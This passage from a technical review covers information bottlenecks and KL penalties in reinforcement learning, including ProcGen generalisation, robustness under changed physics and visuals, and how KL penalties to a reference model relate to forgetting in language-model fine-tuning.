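The generalisation gap followed the same order. Across all games and sampling rules, estimated level information and the gap had a Kendall rank correlation of 0.53, which means that in about three out of four randomly chosen pairs of results, the one with more level information had the larger gap. Part of this correlation reflects differences between games, which also have different scoring scales, so it is weaker evidence about the effect of reducing level information within a single game.

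The sampling rules come closer to such an intervention, and their results are mixed. Minimising level information cut the gap most but lowered training return too much to be worthwhile, and the gap may have shrunk partly because the agent had learned less. Value-loss sampling reduced the gap by less, but it slightly improved training and led to better scores on unseen levels. Garcin and colleagues suggest that this is because the value of a state depends on the rest of the level, so an agent can predict it perfectly only by identifying the level. When the agent's value estimates for a level become very accurate, it may have started to memorise that level, and value-loss sampling then moves on to others.

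The effect varied a great deal between games. In BigFish the classifier's accuracy fell from 80% to below 20% under the alternative sampling rules, and the gap shrank with it. In Maze the accuracy stayed above 80% under every rule and the gap hardly changed. The classifier can often recognise a BigFish level only by its background, which the agent does not need, but it can recognise a Maze level by its walls, which the agent must see to plan a route.

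Because value estimates are linked to memorising, it is unclear whether the policy and the critic should share a code. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) compared PPO agents that shared a code with agents that had separate encoders. With separate encoders, the policy's code held 20% less information about the level than the shared code, and the critic's code held 35% more. The agents with separate encoders also scored better than agents with a shared code and four times as many parameters.

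They illustrate the difference with an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. The policy's correct action depends only on whether the current part is defective. The critic has to predict the total reward still to come, which depends on how many parts are left and so helps to identify the level. Even the policy's ideal code may reveal something about the level. Suppose there are two equally common levels, in which 10% and 50% of the parts are defective. A code that records only "defective" or "sound" carries about 0.15 bits of information about the level. A penalty that removed this information would make the agent accept defective parts or reject sound ones.

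This finding matters for IBAC, whose critic reads the same compressed code as the policy. The code must include the information the critic needs, including information about the level, or the value estimates get worse. Robust Predictable Control avoids this problem by giving the critic the full state. Neither of the two measurement studies trained an agent with a KL bottleneck, so the size of this effect in IBAC is unknown.

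The 2025 study also gives reasons to doubt that reducing information about the level is a goal in itself. Data augmentation improved scores on both training and unseen levels for all three algorithms tested, but barely changed the measured information. Training the policy's code to predict advantages tended to reduce the measured information and made no noticeable difference to scores. Phasic Policy Gradient (PPG), which also regularly trains the policy's code to predict values, gained both level information and performance. Garcin and colleagues attribute its better performance to the large and varied batches it uses for this extra training, which favour information that holds in every level. They nevertheless advise against training objectives that raise level information, because one such objective generally lowered scores.

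They also state that a code with no level information would guarantee a gap of zero, but the earlier agent with the brick table is a counterexample.

### Why removing information is not enough in Maze and Heist

Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023), in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, use a thought experiment to argue that some games need a different approach. In it, the walls and goal in Maze are hidden, so the agent sees only its own position. The observations contain almost nothing that could distinguish one maze from another. An agent with memory can still find the walls by bumping into them, work out which training maze it is in, and follow the route it has memorised.

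An agent trained on 128 mazes with some information hidden from each observation reached the goal in 85% of episodes in those mazes, but did about as well as a random policy in new ones. Hiding the information had not prevented memorisation. If the walls are visible, the agent needs the layout to plan a route, but the layout also identifies the maze. A penalty strong enough to hide the maze's identity would therefore also hide the information the agent needs to find the way out.

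Their method, ExpGen, does not try to remove the information. It starts from the observation that agents trained to explore overfit less than agents trained to reach a goal. The exploring agent earns a reward for reaching images unlike those it has already seen in the episode. After training on 200 levels, the two kinds of agent had these generalisation gaps:

| Game | Trained to explore | Trained on the game's reward |
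|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1.7% | 38.8% |
| Jumper | 8.5% | 27.5% |
| Miner | 4.3% | 13.1% |

ExpGen combines one exploring policy with ten policies trained on the game's reward. If enough of the ten agree on an action, the agent takes it. Otherwise, the exploring policy takes over for a random number of steps, because the agent is probably in a situation its training did not prepare it for. In a new maze, this moves the agent until it reaches a place where the ten agree again.

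ExpGen solved 83% of unseen mazes and 74% of unseen Heist levels, compared with 56% and 24% for PPO. The method was less useful in games where exploration is not the difficulty. In BigFish, for example, it scored 6.0, while IDAAC scored 18.5.

Zisselman and colleagues suggest that exploration generalises because the exploring policy contains no information about the rewards in the training levels. The KL penalty does not limit how much information a policy contains about its training levels. An exploring agent has to see the walls at every step to avoid retracing its path, but a rule such as "follow the left-hand wall" contains no information about any particular maze.

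Zisselman and colleagues name only one earlier method that improved on PPO in both Maze and Heist, but DRIBO's reported scores in those games, 8.5 and 7.7, are slightly higher than ExpGen's 8.3 and 7.4. A single policy may therefore be able to learn more general rules from 200 mazes than the failures of PPO and IDAAC suggest. This does not contradict the thought experiment, because DRIBO's penalty leaves the layout of a maze almost untouched. DRIBO's scores varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 1.6 in both games.

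### The strongest methods on ProcGen

In the 2023 comparison by Zisselman and colleagues, ExpGen with IDAAC supplying the ten reward-seeking policies had the best overall results. The other methods were PPO, value-loss sampling, UCB-DrAC, PPG, IDAAC, ExpGen with PPO, and an earlier ensemble method. None of them has an information bottleneck, and the comparison did not include IBAC-SNI or DRIBO.

Published scores allow a rough comparison with the two bottleneck methods. The table gives scores on unseen levels as percentages of the same PPO scores as before. The averages in the last three rows are calculated from the published game scores.

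| Method | Information bottleneck | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBAC-SNI | Yes | 103 | 86 |
| UCB-DrAC | No | 140 | 119 |
| DRIBO | Yes | 158 | 146 |
| IDAAC | No | 171 | 132 |
| ExpGen with IDAAC | No | 185 | 139 |

Another strong combination, value-loss sampling with UCB-DrAC, has a mean of 176% according to Raileanu and colleagues, and it has no bottleneck either.

ExpGen with IDAAC has the highest mean, and DRIBO has the highest median. DRIBO beats ExpGen with IDAAC in eight games, loses in seven and ties in one. Small differences in this table mean little because the PPO baseline is uncertain. PPO's score in Plunder, for example, is 5.0 in one paper and 7.8 in another, and using the higher score lowers IDAAC's ratio in that game from 4.7 to 3.0.

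Methods with a bottleneck can therefore score very well on unseen levels, but other methods reach similar scores without one. The most informative experiment would be to run DRIBO on ProcGen with and without its KL term, because only that term would change.

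## Tests under changed dynamics, appearance and tasks

The ProcGen experiments test policies on held-out levels, but most of the evidence about distribution shift comes from simulated agents whose bodies, surroundings or camera images change after training. For example, InfoBot agents succeeded in larger mazes, and policies trained with Robust Predictable Control tolerated heavier bodies.

### Longer poles and heavier robots

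The most striking results come from Lu and colleagues, who trained policies with a noisy bottleneck in a narrow range of physical settings and tested them far outside it:

| Task | What changed | Training range | Test range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Push force | 7 to 13 | 1 to 40, then 80 and 160 |
| CartPole | Pole length | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.1 to 1.7, then up to 6.8 |
| HalfCheetah | Torso density | 750 to 1,000 | 50 to 2,000 |
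| Humanoid | Scale of mass and joint damping | 0.8 to 1.25 | 0.5 to 1.55 |

In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. It earns 1 per step, up to 200, until the pole tilts by more than 12 degrees. A baseline with a deterministic encoder and no penalty did well in training but failed at unseen pole lengths. The policy with the bottleneck worked at almost every setting in the wider range. It also scored above 195 in all six combinations of an extreme force (80 or 160) with a pole length of 1.7, 3.4 or 6.8, although Lu and colleagues show no baseline scores for these.

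A force of 160 and a length of 6.8 are each about 12 times the largest training value, but the two changes partly cancel out. A push rotates the pole roughly in proportion to force divided by length, and a longer pole also falls more slowly. The ratio of force to length ranged from about 13 to 29 in training. Of the six extreme combinations, two have a ratio of 24 and one has a ratio of 12, so in these three the pole responds to a push much as it did in training. The other three, with ratios of 47, 47 and 94, are stronger evidence.

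On HalfCheetah, the baseline policy and the policy with the bottleneck both performed worse outside the training densities. The bottleneck policy scored higher than the baseline at most test densities, most clearly for light bodies. On Humanoid, with the best value of β, the bottleneck policy's average reward in unseen settings was about 30% higher than the baseline's.

Lu and colleagues attribute these gains to the bottleneck stopping the network from memorising its training environments. This explanation does not fit CartPole well. Their general set-up gives the agent the physical parameters, but the four variables they list for CartPole are the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and velocity. A network without memory can hardly infer the pole's length from these, so it cannot store a separate response for each length. It can still learn a control rule that is finely tuned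 to poles of about 0.5. The bottleneck may help by favouring a cruder rule that works for many lengths, such as pushing the cart towards the side where the pole is falling.

### How much the choice of β explains

The gains depend on choosing β well. Lu and colleagues raised β gradually during training (annealing) and counted how many of 20 unseen CartPole settings the policy could handle at each stage. The count rose while β was between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵ and then dropped sharply. Their appendix gives the best value as 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is above that range, where the policy should already be failing. The two results may come from different training runs, which would mean that the useful range of β varies between runs.

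They chose β by evaluating the policy at regular intervals during annealing. The evaluations they print for this choice include the test settings, so the test results appear to have guided it. This can considerably exaggerate an improvement. For example, if 20 versions of a policy are equally good and their measured scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 10%, the best will look about 19% better than the average. The effect may be smaller here because successive versions from one training run are not independent, but a fair test would still require choosing β on one set of shifted environments and reporting results on another.

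Under annealing, a policy with a larger β has also trained for longer, so part of the rise and fall could come from the length of training.

Lu and colleagues do not say how many times they trained each agent. Most of their scores are averages over 20 episodes, which reduces the noise in measuring one policy but does not measure how much results vary between training runs. They also conclude that the bottleneck generalised better than dropout and an L2 penalty, but they show no experiment with either.

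Their maze experiment has a useful control but measures something else. They trained an agent on three random mazes, then continued training it on a fourth of the same size. With β = 0.05 the agent reached a reward of 0.9 about twice as fast as the baseline. With β = 0.0001 it learned at about the baseline's speed, which suggests that adding a noisy encoder is not enough without a substantial penalty. But the result concerns the speed of relearning, and the fourth maze comes from the same distribution as the others. (The appendix gives the larger β as 0.005.)

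Malloy, Sims and colleagues (2020), in *Deep RL With Information Constrained Policies*, limited the complexity of the policy itself. They report that their method, Capacity-Limited Actor-Critic, generalised better than alternative approaches when they modified continuous-control environments after training. This adds to the evidence from noisy codes by testing the kind of penalty MIRACLE uses, which Leibfried and Grau-Moya had tested only in the training environments.

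### Noisy sensors and unfamiliar backgrounds

An information penalty should help more with a change in appearance than with a change in physics, because a change in appearance leaves the correct action the same. Pacelli and Majumdar (2020), in *Learning Task-Driven Control Policies via Information Bottlenecks*, tested this with a noisy code that carries over from one step to the next. They penalised the information the code contains about the true state, such as the positions of the robot and a ball, and estimated it with the neural estimator MINE. Their baseline was the same network, including its noise, trained only on the task objective, so the comparison tests the penalty better than one with a deterministic encoder would.

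They also chose β without looking at the test results. For each task, they capped the average training cost and took the version with the lowest estimated information that stayed below the cap.

Pacelli and Majumdar's simplest task shows how a policy can become robust by using less information. A robot starts somewhere on a line between a wall at 0 metres and a pit of lava at 5 metres, and has five steps to reach a target at 3 metres. The baseline used its position sensor to drive straight to the target. The penalised policy drove left until it hit the wall, then moved right by a fixed amount, so it hardly needed the sensor. In training, its average cost was 36.2, compared with 31.0 for the baseline. When the sensor was made very noisy, the baseline's cost rose to 172.4 and the penalised policy's only to 37.4. Because the penalised policy relies on the wall staying in place, the baseline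 would probably do better if the wall moved and the sensor was accurate.

In the second task, a robot uses camera images to position itself where a ball will land. The wall behind the ball was always red brick in training. The table gives the average cost over 1,000 attempts, where missing the ball by one metre adds about 100 to the cost.

| Test condition | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
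| Training background | 8.7 | 18.6 |
| Strong pixel noise | 187.5 | 27.1 |
| New background 1 | 182.1 | 122.7 |
| New background 2 | 214.3 | 79.9 |
| New background 3 | 138.7 | 26.6 |
| New background 4 | 95.4 | 28.1 |
| New background 5 | 82.0 | 37.0 |
| New background 6 | 208.5 | 166.4 |
| New background 7 | 9.2 | 14.9 |

The penalised policy did better than the baseline on six of the seven new backgrounds. The exception was another reddish texture, which hardly affected the baseline. On backgrounds 1 and 6, the penalised policy still missed the ball by more than a metre. As with wall colour in the all-grey mazes, the texture never varied in training, so the penalty did not directly discourage the encoder from responding to it. The policy may have coped better because it relied less on the image overall. The ball followed the same path in every episode, so the robot mainly had to work out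 its own position.

The third task was to pick up a mug using depth images. Pacelli and Majumdar trained on mugs turned by up to 45 degrees either way, then tested at every angle. The failure rate rose from 10.7% to 18.2% without the penalty and from 9.4% to 13.2% with it. When they instead varied the mug's position over a wider area of the table, the two policies failed about equally often (36.7% and 35.8%). Grasping a mug depends heavily on its position and little on its angle.

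Pacelli and Majumdar trained the penalised policies for the ball and the mug starting from the finished baseline, so the extra training may account for some of the difference. They do not report repeating the training with different seeds.

They also present a theorem about robustness. It builds on a standard inequality, which holds for any cost c and any number k > 0:

E_test[c] ≤ (1/k) log E_train[exp(kc)] + (1/k) D(test‖train)

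The theorem replaces the last term with the information in the code, so reducing that information lowers the bound on the cost. But this is valid only if the divergence between test and training is small compared with that information. As the information approaches zero, the theorem covers only tests that match the training distribution. It therefore does not explain why a policy that ignores its sensor withstands a large change in sensor noise.

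### Robots that work out their own physics

On ProcGen, a policy that could identify its level tended to overfit, but a walking robot may need to detect how slippery the ground is and how much it is carrying, because the right movement depends on both. He, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap from the Information Bottleneck Perspective*, therefore used a bottleneck to keep this information and discard the rest.

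A simulator knows quantities that a real robot cannot sense directly, such as friction, mass and the height of the surrounding ground. In their method, the Historical Information Bottleneck (HIB), an encoder compresses the robot's last 50 steps into a code. Three objectives train the encoder:

- The reinforcement-learning loss favours codes that help the robot earn reward.
- A similarity loss, with weight 0.1, makes the code match a representation of the hidden quantities.
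- A KL penalty, also with weight 0.1, pulls the code towards a standard normal prior.

The policy receives the code and the robot's current sensor readings, so the penalty limits only what it learns from the past.

The table shows the average return of a simulated four-legged robot. He et al. varied gravity, friction, motor strength and other properties, first within the training range and then over two wider ranges that include it. DreamWaQ gives the hidden quantities to the critic during training, and RMA trains a student to imitate a teacher that receives them. Domain randomisation only varies the physics during training.

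| Method | Training range | Wider range | Widest range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher with the hidden quantities | 973 | 946 | 922 |
| HIB | 947 | 928 | 905 |
| DreamWaQ | 877 | 820 | 802 |
| RMA | 864 | 829 | 793 |
| Domain randomisation | 224 | 203 | 165 |

HIB outscored the other methods that had no access to the hidden quantities at test time, but most of its lead was present without any shift. It led DreamWaQ by 70 points in the training range and by 103 in the widest range. On a task of spinning an object with a finger, HIB again scored highest among these methods but lost a slightly larger share of its return than DreamWaQ or RMA.

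He and colleagues then ran the policy on a real four-legged robot without further training. The robot came down a 0.6-metre step in all ten attempts with HIB and in none with DreamWaQ. They also pulled one of the robot's legs as it ran, and report that it kept its balance in 75% of ten trials with HIB and 25% with DreamWaQ. Neither percentage is possible with ten trials, so the size of this advantage is uncertain.

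These results support training with hidden information more clearly than they support the KL penalty. A version that trained the encoder on reward alone almost failed, but it lacked both the similarity loss and the penalty. He and colleagues did not test a version that lacked only the penalty, and they do not report how many training runs produced their scores.

Gu and colleagues call a code "observation-sufficient" if it keeps all the information that recent experience gives about the hidden context, such as the weight of a load. They call it "control-sufficient" if a policy that uses it can get as much reward as one given the context itself. If a robot should walk the same way with a load of 1 or 2 kilograms, a control-sufficient code can represent both loads identically.

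Their algorithm, Bottlenecked Contextual Policy Optimization (BCPO), is meant to achieve observation sufficiency. Its encoder takes ten steps of experience as input and is trained with a KL penalty and a contrastive loss, which moves codes from the same context closer together and codes from different contexts further apart. Computing the contrastive loss requires knowing which experiences share a context, so BCPO also uses extra information during training. BCPO separates the two loads even if they require the same movements.

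Gu and colleagues scaled the mass of simulated robots by factors of 0.75 to 2 in training and 0.5 to 2.5 in testing. In CartPole they scaled the pole's length as well. The training range covers 62.5% of the test range, and they drew the test factors uniformly, so the test averages mix familiar and unfamiliar settings.

The most relevant of the seven comparison methods gives the policy the same ten steps of experience without an encoder, a contrastive loss or a penalty. The returns, averaged over five seeds, were:

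| Task | BCPO, training | BCPO, test | Plain history, training | Plain history, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 432 | 365 | 454 | 419 |
| Hopper | 1,470 | 1,234 | 1,588 | 1,477 |
| Walker | 1,740 | 1,652 | 1,888 | 1,742 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,595 | 3,129 | 2,266 | 2,178 |
| Ant | 1,740 | 1,965 | 8 | 102 |
| Humanoid | 2,108 | 2,106 | 726 | 698 |

BCPO had the highest test return of all eight methods on three of the six tasks (HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid), although the text says it led on five. On Humanoid its lead over the next method was only about 1%. Plain history did as badly in training as in testing on Ant and Humanoid, so it had failed to learn those tasks rather than overfitted. On three of the four tasks it did learn, it lost a smaller share of its return than BCPO when the settings changed. The two agents trained on different selections of masses, so these drops in return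 are only roughly comparable.

BCPO used the same schedule on every task, raising β from 0.0001 to 0.1. In a separate test over three seeds, rising schedules worked better than fixed values of 0.1, 0.5 and 1. These runs show that the timing of compression matters, but none kept β at zero throughout, so they don't measure how much of BCPO's performance comes from compression.

### Demonstrators who see less

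An information limit can also apply to the people whose demonstrations a policy learns to clone. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) describes experiments in which the demonstrators saw only part of the task, while the network learned from recordings with the full images. A person who sees only the nearby cells of a maze has to search for the goal instead of walking directly to it, as someone who sees the whole maze would, and a search strategy is more likely to work in another maze.

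In ProcGen's Maze, the researchers recorded 2,000 demonstrations of each kind on 100 levels. Because searching takes more steps, they also trained a network on 4,608 demonstrations by people with a full view, which gave it slightly more steps in total than the blindfolded demonstrations contained. Over ten seeds, the scores on unseen levels were:

| Demonstrations | Total steps | Score on unseen levels |
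|---|---|---|
| Full view | 57,166 | 3.35 |
| Full view, more demonstrations | 115,290 | 3.65 |
| Blindfolded | 103,238 | 6.37 |

This control rules out the amount of data as the main explanation. However, the experiment uses held-out levels and does not test distribution shift.

The researchers also trained a real robot arm to insert pegs into matching holes. People operated the arm while looking through its cameras, with the hole visible, masked or obscured by random noise. The researchers trained the network on square and star-shaped pegs and then tested it on two new shapes.

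| What the demonstrators saw | Successful demonstrations | Robot, plus-shaped peg | Robot, elliptical peg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear images | 100% | 20% | 17% |
| Moderate noise | 96% | 96% | 79% |
| Strong noise | 95% | 58% | 62% |
| Very strong noise | 58% | 21% | 54% |
| Hole masked | 100% | 100% | 96% |

Masking the hole also raised success from 71% to 96% on the square peg and from 67% to 96% on the star. The robot had therefore learned a more reliable way of inserting pegs of both familiar and new shapes. Too much noise removed the benefit because the demonstrators began to fail.

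A bound accompanies the experiments. Suppose there are m training tasks with n demonstrations each, episodes last H steps, and no return exceeds R. Up to constants, the cloned policy's average shortfall from the best policy for each task is at most

RH × [e₁ + e₂ + √(I(T;Z) |A| log(|A|/δ)/m) + log(|Π|m/δ)/n]

with probability at least 1 − 2δ. Here e₁ is the demonstrator's error, e₂ is the network's error in fitting the demonstrations, |A| is the number of actions and |Π| the number of policies the network could represent. I(T;Z) is the information about the task T in the demonstrator's internal representation Z. A blindfold reduces this quantity, so it should allow the policy to generalise from fewer tasks.

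The proof relies on a theorem by Kawaguchi and colleagues, which covers a network that makes its predictions from the compressed code. The cloned network receives the full image rather than the demonstrator's code, so it could still recognise each training maze and memorise the recorded steps. The simplified formula also wrongly becomes zero when I(T;Z) is zero, because it multiplies everything by I(T;Z), while the longer version in the proof has added terms that remain.

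Even if the bound holds as stated, it is too loose for these experiments. With 200 mazes, four actions, episodes of up to 500 steps, a maximum return of 1 and δ = 0.05, the third term alone exceeds the maximum return once I(T;Z) passes about 0.00005 nats, ignoring the omitted constants. The bound also requires a finite set of actions, so it does not apply to the robot arm. The experiments are therefore much better evidence for blindfolding than the theorem is. They use no KL penalty, and they support limiting what the demonstrator knows rather than what the trained policy observes.

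### The results side by side

Only Pacelli and Majumdar's experiments compare networks under distribution shift that differ only in whether they have an information penalty, except that two of their tasks also involved extra training. In the table, "not stated" means that the paper does not give the number of separate training runs.

| Study | Change at test time | Baseline | Effect | Seeds | How β was chosen |
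|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, CartPole | Pole length and push force | Deterministic encoder, no penalty | Success in almost all settings; baseline failed at new lengths | Not stated | Apparently from test results |
| Lu and colleagues, Humanoid | Mass and joint damping | Deterministic encoder, no penalty | About 30% more reward | Not stated | Apparently from test results |
| Pacelli and Majumdar, ball | Background texture | Same network, no penalty | Lower cost on 6 of 7 backgrounds | Not stated | Least information under a cap on training cost |
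| Pacelli and Majumdar, mug | Wider range of angles | Same network, no penalty | 13.2% failures instead of 18.2% | Not stated | Least information under a cap on training cost |
| He and colleagues, four-legged robot | Wider range of physics | DreamWaQ | Return of 905 instead of 802 | Not stated | Fixed at 0.1 |
| Gu and colleagues | Wider range of body mass | Seven other methods | Highest return on 3 of 6 tasks | 5 | One rising schedule for all tasks |
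| *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Maze | Held-out levels, no shift | Full-view demonstrations with similar total steps | Score of 6.37 instead of 3.65 | 10 | No penalty |
| *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, pegs | New peg shapes | Full-view demonstrations | 96–100% success instead of 17–20% | Not stated | No penalty |

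## KL penalties to a reference model in language-model training

A language model is also a policy. Its state is the prompt and the text written so far, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of a word. After a model has learned to predict text, developers often fine-tune it with reinforcement learning, rewarding responses that people prefer or that pass a program's checks. Many also penalise the model for departing from the reference model, a frozen copy made before this fine-tuning. The penalty works like the one for departing from a default policy, except that the reference model does not learn.

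Let x be a prompt and y a complete response, treated as a single action. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, write the objective as

maximise: E[r(x,y)] − β D(π(·|x)‖π_ref(·|x))

The reference model is fixed, so the one-step formula for the best policy gives the solution directly, with no marginal to learn:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Suppose the reference model solves a problem 20% of the time, and the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. At β = 0.5, the optimal policy multiplies the weight of every correct response by e², or about 7.39. The success rate rises to 0.2 × 7.39 / (0.2 × 7.39 + 0.8), or about 0.65. The KL divergence is 0.47 nats, so the expected reward minus the penalty is 0.65 − 0.5 × 0.47 = 0.41, compared with 0.2 for the reference model. The probability of every correct response rises by the same factor, so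 a correct response that was twice as likely as another stays twice as likely.

In general, the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of success by e^(1/β). At β = 0.05 the factor is about 485 million, so the best policy almost always solves a problem that the reference model solves once in a million attempts. As β approaches zero, the best policy approaches the reference model restricted to its correct responses, and the KL divergence in the example approaches −ln 0.2, or 1.61 nats. In theory, small penalty weights therefore hardly limit what a model can learn. However, a real network can't adjust the probability of each response separately, so it usually moves further from the reference model than the task requires, and the penalty also applies to this extra divergence.

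The penalty was originally meant to protect against faulty rewards. When people's preferences define the goal, developers train a reward model to predict those preferences and use its scores as the reward. The scores are most reliable for responses like the ones people compared. A policy that moves far from these may find responses that score highly but nobody would like.

### What the penalty reveals about the training task

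The reference model is also conditioned on the prompt, so the penalty does not limit how much a response depends on the prompt. A model that copies a random ten-digit number from the prompt uses 33 bits of information from it, but incurs no penalty if the reference model would have copied the number too. The penalty can also apply to changes that carry no information about the prompt. If the reference model opens 1% of its responses with "Certainly" and the fine-tuned model opens all of them that way, the penalty is at least ln 100, or 4.6 nats, per response.

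The penalty does limit information about something else: the task the developer chose for fine-tuning. Suppose a developer picks a task T at random, independently of the prompt, and fine-tunes the reference model on it to get the policy π_T. Let p̄ be the average of these policies over all the possible tasks. The identity for default policies then applies, with the prompt as the state and the task as the hidden goal:

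E[D(π_T(·|X)‖π_ref(·|X))] = I(T;Y|X) + E[D(p̄(·|X)‖π_ref(·|X))]

The average penalty, before multiplying by β, is therefore an upper bound on how much someone who knows the prompt can learn about the fine-tuning task from a response.

For example, suppose the reference model answers a question with A 20% of the time, B 20% and something else 60%. The developer is equally likely to choose a task that rewards A or one that rewards B. At β = 0.5, training on either task raises the probability of the rewarded answer to 65%, with a KL divergence of 0.47 nats from the reference model. Of this, 0.24 nats are information about which task the developer chose. The other 0.23 nats arise because both tasks make the remaining answers rarer, which is evidence of fine-tuning but not of its purpose.

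The KL penalty is an information bottleneck between the fine-tuning task and each individual response. The weights can still store a great deal about the training set, as they did for the agent with the brick table, so a small penalty per response does not imply a small generalisation gap.

### KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting

Most experiments on the reference-model penalty measure forgetting, the loss of abilities that a model had before fine-tuning. The tests involve distribution shift, since they come from a different distribution than the fine-tuning prompts, but the model could already do these tasks before fine-tuning. A good score therefore shows that fine-tuning did little damage, which is a weaker result than showing that a newly learned skill works in new conditions.

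In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small language model, separately on mathematics, science questions and software tool use. They also trained OpenVLA 7B, a model that controls a robot arm, to pick up a can. They tried many combinations of settings for each task. When the two methods scored equally on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved the models' earlier abilities much better.

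The KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models, measured on prompts from the new task, predicted the amount of forgetting. In the language-model experiments, a quadratic curve in this divergence explained 71% of the variation. The fit was closer in a toy experiment, where a small network learned to classify clothes and digits and then trained only on telling even digits from odd ones:

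| Measure of change on the toy task | Share of variation in forgetting explained |
|---|---|
| D(π_ref‖π) | 96% |
| D(π‖π_ref), the order used in the penalty | 93% |
| Total variation distance between outputs | 80% |
| Change in the network's weights, three measures | 34–58% |

None of the language-model or robot runs included a KL penalty, so although measured KL divergence predicts forgetting, the results do not establish that penalising it prevents forgetting. A higher learning rate, for instance, could increase both the divergence and the forgetting.

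Shenfeld and colleagues also used the toy task to run something closer to an intervention. They calculated which labels would make the network perfectly accurate while changing its outputs as little as possible. Supervised training on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. They also trained a network to copy the outputs of one trained by reinforcement learning, and the two forgot roughly the same amount. Forgetting depended more on the trained network's outputs than on the algorithm used to train it.

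Reinforcement learning may stay close to the reference model because it learns from the model's own responses. In the earlier example, the nearest policy that is always correct is the reference model restricted to its correct responses, at a divergence of 1.61 nats. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that reinforcement learning with a 0-or-1 reward converges to this policy even without a penalty, under assumptions that neural networks do not generally satisfy. The proof also requires each update to go nearly all the way to the reweighted distribution. A small gradient step instead favours correct responses that are already common. If two correct responses have probabilities of 0.15 and 0.05, the first step raises the score of the more common one three times as much, and the gap between them widens.

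Chen and colleagues found a weaker relationship in their own experiments. Across models, training methods and tasks, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52, so a straight line would explain only 27% of the variation. Reinforcement learning had both the smallest divergences and the least forgetting, but among supervised runs a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting. For example, when Llama 3.2 1B trained on general-knowledge questions, copying its own correct answers produced a smaller divergence than copying a larger model's answers (39.3 versus 48.4) but a larger loss on other tasks (34.6 versus 28.9 percentage points).

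### Training with and without the penalty

To test whether the KL penalty affects the balance between learning and forgetting, Chen and colleagues trained models with the penalty (β = 0.05) and without it (β = 0). They used GRPO, a common algorithm that samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares each response's reward with the group's average. They trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic puzzles. Removing the penalty hardly changed the balance, except in Llama models trained on instruction following.

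GRPO caused little forgetting, so the KL penalty had little to prevent. On general knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B gained 14.6 points with GRPO and lost nothing on average on other tasks. With supervised fine-tuning, it gained 11.1 points and lost an average of 38.5 elsewhere. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to GRPO's training on the model's own current responses. Supervised fine-tuning also caused little forgetting when they used responses newly generated by the current model at the start of each pass through the data.

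Other experiments have found severe forgetting under reinforcement learning, which leaves more room for the penalty to help. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CFA*, trained models that read both images and text on a single task and then tested them on ten benchmarks. Average scores could stay flat while one ability collapsed, because other abilities improved. They therefore reported the benchmark with the largest relative fall. These are the results after training on questions about medical images:

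| Model | GRPO | GRPO with KL penalty | CFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | −67.4% | −36.0% | −0.3% |
| InternVL3.5-1B | −56.6% | −25.6% | −5.1% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | −13.4% | −52.7% | −3.6% |

The penalty roughly halved the worst fall on two models and made it about four times as large on the third. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of this inconsistency may be due to chance.

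CFA, the method that Kumar and colleagues propose, instead penalises changes in the model's predictions on 1,280 sequences of random tokens, relative to predictions recorded before training. Although the sequences are meaningless, keeping the model's behaviour on them stable also protected abilities unrelated to the new task. Comparing CFA with the KL penalty does not isolate the effect of where change is measured, because CFA also uses a different measure of distance and was added to GSPO, a variant of GRPO. The effect of CFA is clearer against GSPO alone, which had worst falls of 43.1% on InternVL and 48.0% on Gemma.

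Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, explain why the usual penalty may be in the wrong place. It compares the models on prompts from the new task, while forgetting depends on how behaviour changes on old tasks. They prove that

loss on an old task ≤ B √(H D_old/2)

where B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum number of tokens in a response, and D_old is the average KL divergence per token from the old policy to the new one, measured on the old task. The bound is strict about what it needs. With rewards between 0 and 1 and responses of up to 500 tokens, guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 requires an average divergence of no more than 0.00004 nats per token. A penalty measured on new prompts controls D_old only if the new prompts resemble the old ones.

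This argument is compatible with the correlation that Shenfeld and colleagues found. Aggressive training may change a model's behaviour on old and new tasks together, so either change predicts the other. If a penalty reduces only the change on new-task prompts, that change no longer predicts the change on old tasks.

Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B on five tasks in sequence and conclude that the usual penalty hinders learning without reliably improving retention. Their results for this model are more favourable to the penalty than that:

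| Training | Average accuracy just after learning each task | Average accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% |
| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% |
| CPO | 69.7% | 67.3% |

With the penalty, GRPO learned the tasks almost as well as without it and lost 6.5 points by the end instead of 10.9. Luo and colleagues' CPO did much better by restricting changes to the weights that had moved most in earlier tasks. When Kumar and colleagues adapted CPO to a single task, though, its largest drop was 64.7%, on Qwen3-VL-8B. They had to split one training run into three artificial stages, so this result does not test CPO in the setting it was designed for.

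### Learning new problems without losing old solutions

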